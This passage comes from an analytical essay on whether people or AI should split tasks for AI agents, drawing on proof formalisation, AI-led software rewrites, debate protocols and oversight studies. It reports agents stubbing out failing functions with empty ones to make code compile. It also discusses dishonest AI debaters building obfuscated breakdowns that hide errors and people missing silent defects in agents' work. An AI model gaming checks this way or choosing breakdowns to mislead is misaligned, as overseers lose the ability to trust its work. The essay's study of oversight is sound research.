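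The number of similar problems also matters. Elicit's users ask the same questions about thousands of papers, but a mathematician may have only five open problems that resemble each other. Spending 40 hours on a procedure for those five would come to eight hours per problem, four times as long as splitting each one by hand.

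## Who divided the work in large proof and software projects

The experiments so far used small problems. Since 2025, AI has also done most of the work in several very large projects. Accounts of these projects show that people still do some of the splitting, usually once, near the top of the tree, and often along existing divisions.

### Mathematics with a human blueprint

Before AI could prove much, mathematicians formalising a long proof started with a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language with a separate entry for every definition and lemma. Each entry lists the earlier entries it relies on, and software turns these lists into a graph whose colours show which lemmas are ready to prove and which are finished. A volunteer can choose any lemma already stated in Lean and prove it while assuming the lemmas it depends on, even if nobody has proved those yet. Each lemma is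 therefore a self-contained subtask, and Lean checks the proof.

In late 2023, the mathematician Terence Tao used a blueprint to formalise a proof he had just written with three colleagues. It proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets that grow very little when their members are added together. Volunteers finished the formalisation in about three weeks, and they could work on single lemmas without following the whole argument. In Ought's relay, by contrast, a bug survived to the last player in a chain of 41. But Tao and his colleagues had already found the proof, so the blueprint only divided the checking of a known argument, which is easier than dividing an open problem.

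AI now fills in human outlines on a much larger scale. Aditya Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the start-up Axiom formalised the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebra and geometry that Johan de Jong began in 2005. Axiom's agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The text already put the theorems in order, since each builds on earlier ones. Axiom added only a loose hierarchy, within which the agents found their own tasks and worked in parallel. At first, an in-house Lean expert also had to teach them what good formal mathematics looks like. People therefore supplied the top-level division of the work, through two decades of writing for human readers, and AI divided the rest.

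Some experts think the top-level division of the work still needs a lot of human attention. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support using AI to formalise the whole subject but want the effort to be coordinated. They expect a badly done effort to waste resources at best, and more likely to cause lasting damage. A proof checker offers little protection because two groups of agents can define the same object in incompatible ways and both versions will pass.

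### Proofs that began with a single prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each solution took an average of three hours of computing. The prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists the exceptions, which include a result on the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

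Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000, which is too little to pay for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. For nearly all of these problems, then, the model chose the lemmas after people had chosen the question. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints about the approach.

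The model succeeded in 372 of about 4,000 attempts, or 9.3 per cent. If Ann had split every problem beforehand, at two hours each, she would have needed 8,000 hours, or 21.5 hours for each problem on which the model made progress. She couldn't have saved time by splitting only the problems that the model would solve, because nobody knew which those were. It would make more sense for her to split the 3,628 failures, which would take 7,256 hours, but there is no evidence on how many of them the model would then solve.

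People did more of the work after the model found a solution than before. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* covers an earlier batch of ten open problems, which the model solved for about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised the arguments.

#### What the proof code covers

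The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. The code is strong evidence, but if an AI wrote it, someone first has to check that it proves what the paper claims. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the Xena Project counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. In factored cognition terms, Lean had checked a branch of the tree but not the root. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than the corollary.

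The formal and written proofs can also break the problem down differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper to understand why the theorem is true may therefore be reading different lemmas from the ones Lean checked.

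The largest proofs are too long for people to write or check every step. OpenAI's existence proof for Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, runs to 1,147 pages. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes a company statement that the model finished the written version on 9 September and the formal one on 16 October, so formalising it took up to 37 days. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the checker on the proof and has full confidence in it.

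If such a proof had one lemma for every 1,000 lines (an invented figure), it would have 17,000 lemmas. At two hours each, Ann would need 34,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work, to choose them. A person could still choose the ten or twenty main steps. At this size, a rule that only people may split tasks can't apply all the way down the tree, so it would have to specify how far down it applies.

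### Programs that already had parts

Bun is a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes how the work was divided. Sumner himself decided to replace all 535,496 lines at once instead of gradually, and to have the new code follow the old almost line by line. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical patterns, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for the other agents.

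Sumner split the rest of the work into phases, in which agents translated the files, fixed the compiler errors, got the basic commands to run, and then worked through the failing tests. Sumner rarely had to write a list of subtasks, because the old program and the tools supplied one. The lists included 1,448 files to translate, about 16,000 compiler errors at one stage, and 972 test files that failed in the first full run on the project's test servers. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on these lists at a time. For each change, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

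Three hours of preparation for 1,448 files comes to 7.5 seconds per file. That leaves out the time Sumner spent setting up about 50 workflows and watching them for most of the 11 days. He doesn't give his total hours, but even all 264 hours in those 11 days would come to only 11 minutes per file. Splitting each file by hand at Ann's pace would have taken 2,896 hours.

Unforeseen problems took much of Sumner's attention. Two minutes into the main run, agents started undoing each other's work through the shared version control system. Later, when the goal was to make everything compile, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Each time, Sumner had the instructions changed and let the agents redo the work, so a single correction could improve hundreds of pieces.

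Sumner's breakdown also had faults. He wanted to divide the program into about 100 separately compiled units, but many parts had circular references to each other, and his earlier attempt to untangle them wasn't enough. Claude then repaired his split by working out where the code should go and moving it.

Another fault came from the division into phases. An agent set the size of a block of memory to 64 as a stand-in and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The original value was as high as 2,048, so the new program could store about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and large projects ran into the limit. A test suite with more than a million assertions hadn't caught the fault. The team has since fixed all 19 known regressions, including this one.

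#### One component at a time

GitHub made the opposite choice when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Stephen Toub (2026) argues that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. The team replaced one component per pull request (a proposed change that others can review) and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests in about 14.5 weeks, checked by automated tests and human review.

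Toub estimated that he spent roughly three weeks on the project and that the AI cost about $120,000, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). At 40 hours a week, that is 120 hours for 128 pieces, or about 56 minutes per piece, including everything else he did for the project. The pieces averaged 800,000/128 = 6,250 lines of new code. GitHub's slogan of one engineer and a team of agents is true only in a narrow sense, because other people's work made the total human time higher. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs.

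Rewrites suit AI agents because the old program serves as a specification, as Engineer's Codex explains, although agents tend to miss behaviour hidden in the old code. The old program also shows how to divide the work. Its original programmers spent years deciding what belongs in which file and which parts may depend on which, and a rewrite that keeps the architecture reuses those decisions. Ought asked its participants to divide a problem that nobody had divided before, which neither Sumner nor Toub had to do.

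#### A product built from nothing

One OpenAI team had to start from an empty folder when it began an internal product in late August 2025. Its AI agent, Codex, was to write every line, as @IT's *5カ月でコード100万行を生成してソフトウェア構築 AIコーディングを生かすための工夫とは？* recounts. Progress was slower than expected at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure to pursue high-level goals. The engineers therefore split large goals into smaller blocks, such as design, code, review and tests, had Codex build those, and used them for more complex tasks. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code and 1,500 accepted pull requests.

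The team's rate was 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. With eight-hour days, each took 8/3.5 = 2.3 hours of an engineer's time. Measured by the amount of code, the gap to GitHub's rewrite is much wider:

- OpenAI's product: 1,500 × 2.3 hours / 1,000 = about 3.4 hours per 1,000 lines
- GitHub's rewrite: 120 hours / 800 = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes, per 1,000 lines

Part of this 23-fold difference must come from better models, since GitHub finished its rewrite much later, and part from the colleagues' hours missing from GitHub's figure. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. But some of the difference probably reflects the effort of deciding what to build and in what order. As Codex produced more code, however, the OpenAI team's bottleneck became people's capacity to check its quality, rather than splitting the work. The team responded by letting Codex operate the product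 and read its logs so it could do more of the testing itself.

| Project | Who set the pieces | Number of pieces | Human time | Main checks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscripts | The model, for nearly all results | About 4,000 problems, mostly one prompt each | Choosing and posing problems, some editing | Lean, for under half the papers | About 3 hours of computing per solution |
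| Bun | Sumner set the phases, and the old program supplied the pieces | 1,448 files, then errors and failing tests | 3 hours of preparation, then monitoring | Existing tests, reviewing agents | 11 days |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | The team, following the old program's components | 128 pull requests | About 3 weeks for Toub, plus colleagues | Tests, human review | 14.5 weeks |
| OpenAI's internal product | Engineers at first, with Codex doing more over time | About 1,500 pull requests | About 430 working days (1,500/3.5) | Tests, reviewing agents, human checks | 5 months |

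### A lead model that assigns the work

In other systems, a model routinely divides the work. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one in which a lead model, Claude Opus 4, receives a research question, writes a plan, and assigns parts of the search to copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The copies work in parallel and return their results to the lead model, which can then start more copies. On Anthropic's internal research tests, this system scored 90.2 per cent higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone.

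The system with a lead model also used far more computing. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so the system used about 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token count alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from more searching and less from a clever division of the question. Zenkner and colleagues found a similar effect from extra solver calls in program synthesis.

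The lead model wasn't good at splitting questions without help. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and vague instructions led several of them to run the same searches. Anthropic's engineers wrote rules for how many subagents to use for a question and what each assignment must contain. The engineers thus put their knowledge of how to split questions into one set of instructions that applies to every later question, much as Elicit's developers did with their procedures.

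*Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents or more build a web browser by working on different parts of it at once. They wrote about 1.3 million lines in six days, and the browser could display Google's home page, although it had many bugs and relied on some existing components. Nearly all of the code compiled, but that is the easiest check to pass, and the fault lay in how the pieces fitted together, as in Ought's tree about the Chinese film. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain one of the existing components, called the result "a tangle of spaghetti" whose design could never support a real web engine. He thinks AI could build one if people were involved at every level. The models used are now several generations old, so newer ones might well design the browser better.

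### Successes without a comparison group

Nobody rewrote Bun a second time with Claude choosing the phases, or gave OpenAI's 4,000 problems to the same model with a mathematician's outline attached. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun by hand, which is 6,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year each. That estimate compares using AI with not using it. We can't use it to work out how much time Sumner's own decisions added or saved, because the agents would still have done nearly all the work if Claude had made those decisions too.

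His interventions are especially hard to value. When he noticed the empty functions, he may have saved the project, or the failing tests might have exposed them a day later anyway. A log of human hours wouldn't settle this, since the important contribution can be a single sentence. Counts of human time for OpenAI's manuscripts also leave out the decades mathematicians spent turning vague questions into precise conjectures before anybody wrote a prompt, which is also a kind of decomposition.

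The published projects are also not a random sample, since a company has little reason to write at length about a rewrite it abandoned. Sumner works for Anthropic, whose model he used, and GitHub sells the product it used for its own rewrite. OpenAI's release is more informative about selection because it includes the number of problems tried.

Most of the big successes also had a check that could easily be run thousands of times. When a lemma fails in a formal proof, the model has a reason to revise how it divided the proof, and when a test fails in a software rewrite, the failure shows which code needs work. Open-ended research rarely provides such clear feedback, so a model could keep a poor first division of a research question for a long time, or overlook which of the returned answers should change the plan.

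That may make open-ended research the most promising place to have a person divide the work. But a person would get no clearer signal than the model does, and none of these projects shows whether a person's division of an open-ended question would lead to better results.

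## What a breakdown chosen by people protects against

A rule that only people may split problems is worth its drawbacks only if it prevents faults that remain despite certificates and a reader's approval. Even if every piece is certified, the pieces together may not answer the original question, a formal statement may differ from what its writer meant, or the breakdown may be too large for anyone to follow.

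### When every piece is correct and the result is still wrong

In the experiments behind Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, people played both the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false. The honest debater had to dispute one of the claims, but none of them was wrong. The researchers fixed this by adding a question to every round about which answer the subanswers support, so that the debaters could argue about the inference itself. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a related fault in an automated system that merges answered subquestions into a shorter question. The answer to the shorter question sometimes no longer settles the original one.

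Formal proofs are safer in this respect, because the proof checker confirms that the lemmas imply the theorem. But it confirms this only for the theorem as someone has written it in the formal language. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the danger with the extreme value theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum.

Suppose a chemist wants proof that a reactor has a best temperature, meaning one whose yield is at least as high as the yield at any other. K is the set of permitted temperatures, from 0 to 100 degrees, and f(x) is the yield at temperature x according to a known formula. An AI returns three lemmas:

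1. K is compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints.
2. f is continuous on K.
3. For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

It presents the third lemma as the theorem, and the checker accepts everything. What the chemist wanted and what the AI proved differ only in the order of two phrases:

- wanted: there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)
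- proved: for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)

The second statement is trivial, because x can equal y, and every temperature is at least as good as itself. It would hold even if there were no best temperature. For example, if the reactor could run only strictly between 0 and 100 degrees, and the yield rose steadily with temperature, a slightly higher temperature would always be better, but the "theorem" would still be true. The only sign of this problem within the breakdown is that nothing uses the first two lemmas.

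*The Faithfulness Gap* also gives a version that omits the condition that K is nonempty. That version is false because an empty set has no maximum, so a prover would fail and somebody would notice. A proof checker therefore exposes many statements that are too strong, but it accepts statements that are too weak.

Such mismatches are common. In the same paper's pilot study, 19 per cent of an AI's formal statements in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that an AI agent produced valid Lean code for 87.2 per cent of statements, but that only 57.7 per cent also scored at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness from both of two AI judges. The judges' strictness may explain part of that gap.

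Researchers are also building checks for this fault. *FaithSieve* (2026) gives a language model a checklist that covers whether the objects are the same, the implications run in the right direction, the quantifiers are in the right order, and the statement has any content. Two of those items would have caught the chemist's problem. The tool in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses ordinary code to trace whether a Lean proof is complete, and a language model to judge whether its statement matches the paper's. A simpler precaution is to lock the statement before anyone tries to prove it. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute passes on Elliot Glazer's suggestion to put every open problem in its own file, so anyone can see whether a submitted proof changed the theorem.

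#### Would a person make the same mistakes?

A person could easily make most of these mistakes. Students often confuse the two orders in the chemist's example. The usual English sentence, "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", omits the condition that the set is not empty, so a person who translated it word for word would get the false version. Ought's staff left a necessary question out of their tree about the Chinese film.

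Excessive size is different, because some breakdowns are too long for anyone to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short in a form that an AI can judge, but far too long for even the AI to write out in steps that a person can judge. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written, but at one line per second, a person would need about 4,700 hours to read its 17 million lines. Requiring a human breakdown would have avoided this problem only because the proof would not have been written.

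In formal mathematics, people get most of the available protection by writing or carefully reading the theorem and the definitions it depends on. A badly chosen lemma wastes computing time but can't make a false theorem pass.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Outside mathematics, people may want a breakdown because it lets them see how the AI reached its answer. This only works if the breakdown is faithful, meaning it reflects what determined the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* tested this in 2023 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For example, the model split the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore into two questions about when each band formed. The results are dated, since the model was from the same period as Claude 1.3.

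| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions answered together | Subquestions answered in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning contained a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

A model that uses its stated reasoning should change its answer when someone tampers with that reasoning. By this test, both kinds of splitting were much more faithful than ordinary reasoning. Only isolating the subquestions helped against the user's wrong suggestion, presumably because the separate subquestions didn't contain it. Isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, but it still did slightly better than giving the model worked examples and asking for a direct answer (79.7 per cent). The three methods hardly differed when the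 bias came from examples whose answer was always A.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, retested isolated subquestions on three newer but fairly small models, using 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. Their main measure is the correlation between how much each fact in a question affects the answer and how often the explanation credits that fact. This correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.83, from 0.73 to 0.78 and from 0.62 to 0.72, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. On a second measure, which tests whether the explanation helps predict the model's answer to a changed question, two models improved slightly and the third fell from 0.10 to 0.03. The large gains of 2023 were therefore not clearly reproduced in these models.

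Answering subquestions in isolation can fail to remove a model's bias, partly because the model sees the full question while it chooses them. Suppose it must choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and tends to favour women. It could ask only about the qualities in which the woman is stronger, which would favour her even though every isolated answer was fair. In the model Luo and colleagues examined most closely, 12 facts influenced answers without proper credit, and isolated subquestions did not reduce that number. Deleting the facts that the first explanation had not credited, then asking again, reduced it to six.

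A manager who reads both applications before writing the subquestions could be biased in the same way. The benefit found in 2023 came from isolating the subquestions, which a model had written, so it is not a reason to have a person write them. Hiding the applicants' sex from whoever writes the subquestions would address this bias more directly.

### Mistakes that an honest opponent cannot find

All of these faults can happen by accident. A model rewarded in training for convincing people might also learn to choose breakdowns that hide a wrong answer. Debate is supposed to prevent this by having a second AI point out the flaw, but Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which both sides know there is a mistake and neither knows where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

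Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen for being extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater claims that it is and splits the claim in two: it has no prime factor smaller than some number X, and none larger than X. At least one half must be false, but an honest debater could reliably tell which one only if they could factor the number. Splitting the halves again only creates more claims of the same kind. Checking at random is hopeless because there are more than 10³⁰⁸ possible divisors up to the number's square root.

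The honest debater can present a proof that the quick test is reliable. Her opponent replies that this proof probably contains a mistake too, though he can't say where. The judge sees two long arguments, and almost any step she checks in either is correct.

Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to recognise this trick with factors, but they could construct less recognisable versions for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Before long he is either defending a true claim or is allowed to assume several false ones. Honest arguments look much the same. One about icebergs had more than 20 questions and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident at the leaves to side with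 the honest debater, a standard that Ought's judges fell far short of.

#### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true.
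3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn.
4. After the last round, a person judges the claim they have reached. Alice scores according to how far off Bob was, provided that she named the right direction.

In the earlier rounds, Bob's new estimates take the place of the person's judgment, and later rounds count for more.

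Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 25 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 25 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about 6 points (1/4²), and after five levels by 0.1 points (1/4⁵). Alice can't exploit the flaw because it is hidden from her as well as from Bob.

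However, Bob can use the same caution against an honest Alice, who is only sure to win if her breakdown is stable. A breakdown is stable if, when each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a small number. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ = 4. But if an argument needs all of its n steps, a different step could fail each time, and the conclusion would fail with probability n × ε. This makes ρ = n, so a chain of 1,000 steps is extremely unstable.

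Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can beat dishonest arguments on average, even when those arguments are unstable. The protocol is therefore safe, but it is sometimes useless because it also rejects honest arguments that are long and fragile, which were half of the original problem. It also suits only breakdowns into a few subclaims, because the limit they prove on Bob's computing contains the factor 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four and more than a billion for ten. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the first definition of stability.

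*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with spot checks. Alice might claim that most of 99 papers support a statistical method. If she says 66 do, but most of the 99 actually don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. A random check then has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim, and 11 checks find one at least 95 per cent of the time. If she says only 50 do, a single false claim is enough to overturn the majority, and 11 checks find it just 22 per cent of the time (11/50). Bob may therefore object that a breakdown depends too much on single pieces, and Alice loses if he is right.

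This makes honesty the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other one does. But the human time can still be large. With d levels, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1/64, at which a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie takes 191 runs. If the person needs ten minutes (an invented figure) to judge the single claim at the end of each run, this comes to about 32 hours, or 16 times as long as Ann needs to write a breakdown. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better on such a problem.

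#### What a human author changes

If the solver might be dishonest, a human breakdown offers a protection that certificates don't, because the solver can't mislead Ann through its choice of pieces. Ann may leave out an important question, but she doesn't arrange the pieces to make her mistake as hard as possible to find. This benefit is more specific than the general case for supervising an AI's process, and it disappears when a program can check every step, as in a formal proof.

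A serious limitation of relying on explicit human breakdowns is that it would exclude many of experts' correct answers along with the dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in far more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with steps that a layperson can check. Much of what experts know comes from experience with many similar cases.

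### What people notice in an AI's plan

Reading a breakdown protects against its faults only if the reader notices them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Half of the participants could edit the plan, and half could correct the actions as they happened. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

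| | Assistant acts alone | User supervises the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan left as the AI wrote it | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant. People who did both jobs got two more tasks in a hundred right than people who did neither, and the researchers paid them for ten extra minutes, or about 1.7 minutes per task.

The averages combine opposite effects. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them and always failed. When people could edit the plan, 10 to 13 per cent of the results were correct; the rest failed because the flaw remained or for some other reason. In the alarm task, the AI's plan was already perfect, and editing made it worse, lowering success from 95 to 75 per cent when people did not supervise the actions. In the travel task,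 the plan was fine but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary, and supervising the actions raised success from about 5 to about 22 per cent.

Three of the six plans had faults, but people who could only read the plans said they trusted these three about 87 per cent of the time on average. People who could edit the plans did hardly better, misjudging about 84 per cent of their final plans for the same tasks. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

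The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, so its failure rates are badly out of date. Human attention has not improved in the same way, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed it, and some misinterpreted visible evidence of it.

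A better display doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people who checked records of an agent's work. With the existing display, they missed small errors that had large effects. They found errors faster with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

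*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that approving an agent's decisions is hard because the approver has to judge each one as an expert would, while keeping track of the agent's goals, its plan and everything it has done so far. The evidence is also limited because controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes. A chemist who has spent years on her reactor might read a plan for it much more carefully than a paid volunteer reads a plan to set an alarm.

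### Writing, editing, approving and spot-checking

People can be involved in a breakdown to four different degrees. The following comparison of the time they take uses invented numbers. Suppose a breakdown has 20 pieces. Ann takes two hours to write it, or six minutes per piece, and two minutes to read a piece or the root question. When she edits, she rewrites three pieces. When she spot-checks, she reads the root question and four random pieces.

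| Ann's part | Her time | Faults it can prevent | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 20 × 6 = 120 minutes | Pieces chosen to mislead her, breakdowns too large to follow | Her own omissions and false beliefs |
| Editing | 21 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 60 minutes | Any fault she notices | Plausible faults, and new ones she adds |
| Approving | 21 × 2 = 42 minutes | Any fault she notices, if she rejects the plan | Plausible faults, and errors in carrying out the plan |
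| Spot-checking | 5 × 2 = 10 minutes | A misstated root, and faults that affect many pieces | Most single faults, and missing pieces |

If Ann recognises every fault she reads and checks four random pieces out of 20, she finds a single bad piece 20 per cent of the time, and at least one of five bad pieces 72 per cent of the time. Reading all 20 would find every bad piece, but only if she were a perfect reader. People in He and colleagues' study distrusted about 13 per cent of the faulty plans they could only read. At that rate, 42 minutes of approving would catch fewer single faults than ten minutes of perfect spot-checking. How well Ann examines each piece therefore matters more than how many she looks at.

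Approval also covers only what the plan contains. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value that the agent fills in later. If the agent has already done something irreversible, asking for approval only tells the person what happened.

No published study has compared all four on the same breakdowns, and in *Plan-Then-Execute* nobody wrote a plan from scratch. The most useful new study would compare people who write a breakdown with people who approve one that an AI has deliberately made misleading, because a human author should help most in that case. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists what a test of oversight should measure, including how many faults people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes and whether the work recovers. Without such results, nobody knows how many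 misleading breakdowns Ann's extra 78 minutes of writing would prevent.

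## An estimate of the throughput and capability lost

Nobody has run the matched experiment that would measure the loss in throughput or capability with current models, so the estimate below is a calculation. It has few inputs, and readers can replace any value they doubt.

### How much work one split buys

Suppose every split replaces one question with b subquestions, so the number of leaves grows by b − 1. A tree that starts from one question and ends with L leaves then needs (L − 1)/(b − 1) splits. With b = 4, a tree of 64 leaves takes 63/3 = 21 splits. If a person needs h = 10 minutes for each split, she spends 210 minutes splitting.

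If each leaf replaces w = 60 minutes of human work, the AI does 64 hours of work in return for those 3.5 hours, which is 18.3 times as much. In a large tree L − 1 is nearly the same as L, so

speed-up ≈ w(b − 1)/h.

With h = 10 minutes and b = 4, the person spends h/(b − 1), or 3.3 minutes, on decomposition for each leaf. The speed-up is therefore 1.5 for five-minute leaves, 18 for one-hour leaves and 144 for eight-hour leaves. If the leaves take less than 3.3 minutes each, she would be faster doing the whole job herself.

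### How many agents one person can keep busy

The speed-up compares splitting with working alone. To find the throughput loss, we also need to know how many agents are waiting. The person adds three leaves every ten minutes. If a leaf takes an agent t = 30 minutes, she has added nine by the time the agent finishes, so she can keep about

t(b − 1)/h = 30 × 3/10 = 9 agents

busy. An AI splitter that needs almost no time could keep a whole pool of N agents busy, so per hour of clock time

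throughput loss = 1 − t(b − 1)/(hN),

or zero if she can keep up with the pool. A pool of 100 loses 91 per cent of its potential throughput, and a pool of nine loses nothing.

Robotics engineers have used nearly the same formula for two decades. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once, and relate it to how long a robot stays usefully active and how long the person needs to interact with it. In their user studies, fan-out levelled off at about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *Plan or not* (2014) is more relevant to whether the person or the machine should split the task. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, one person could handle 2.30 robots that were able to plan and 1.66 that were not. Keeping the planning with the person therefore reduced the number of robots she could handle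 by 28 per cent (1 − 1.66/2.30).

Throughput per hour of human time doesn't depend on the size of the pool. If a person needs q minutes to pose a problem and read the result, regardless of who splits it, and H minutes to split it, then splitting by hand reduces this throughput by H/(q + H). With q = 15, the loss is 10/25 = 40 per cent for a problem with four leaves, which takes 10 minutes to split, and 210/225 = 93 per cent for one with 64 leaves, which takes 210 minutes.

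### Where the simple version goes wrong

The calculation so far assumes that all leaves are useful, that the AI splits work instantly and that nothing has to be redone. It also assumes that work arrives evenly and that there is always enough to divide.

The AI's splitting time affects the estimate least. If the AI needs three minutes per split, each leaf takes an agent 31 minutes instead of 30, and the loss for the pool of 100 falls from 91.0 to 90.7 per cent. If the AI made 16 attempts at every split, taking 48 minutes, it would add 16 minutes per leaf. The AI's pool would then do the work of 100 × 30/46 = 65 agents, and the loss would be 1 − 9/65, or 86 per cent.

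Whether 100 leaves exist at the same time matters far more. In debugging, each repair may reveal the next fault, and no splitter can assign a fault that nobody has found. If only 12 leaves can run at once, the AI splitter keeps 12 agents busy and the human splitter keeps nine busy, so the loss in throughput is 25 per cent however large the pool of agents is.

Uneven timing hurts small pools. Suppose nine agents each ask for a new leaf when they finish, and both the agents' times and the person's vary at random (exponentially, in the standard formula for one mechanic who looks after nine machines). The person is then idle for a share

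1 / Σ [9!/(9 − k)!] / 9ᵏ = 1/4.46 = 22 per cent

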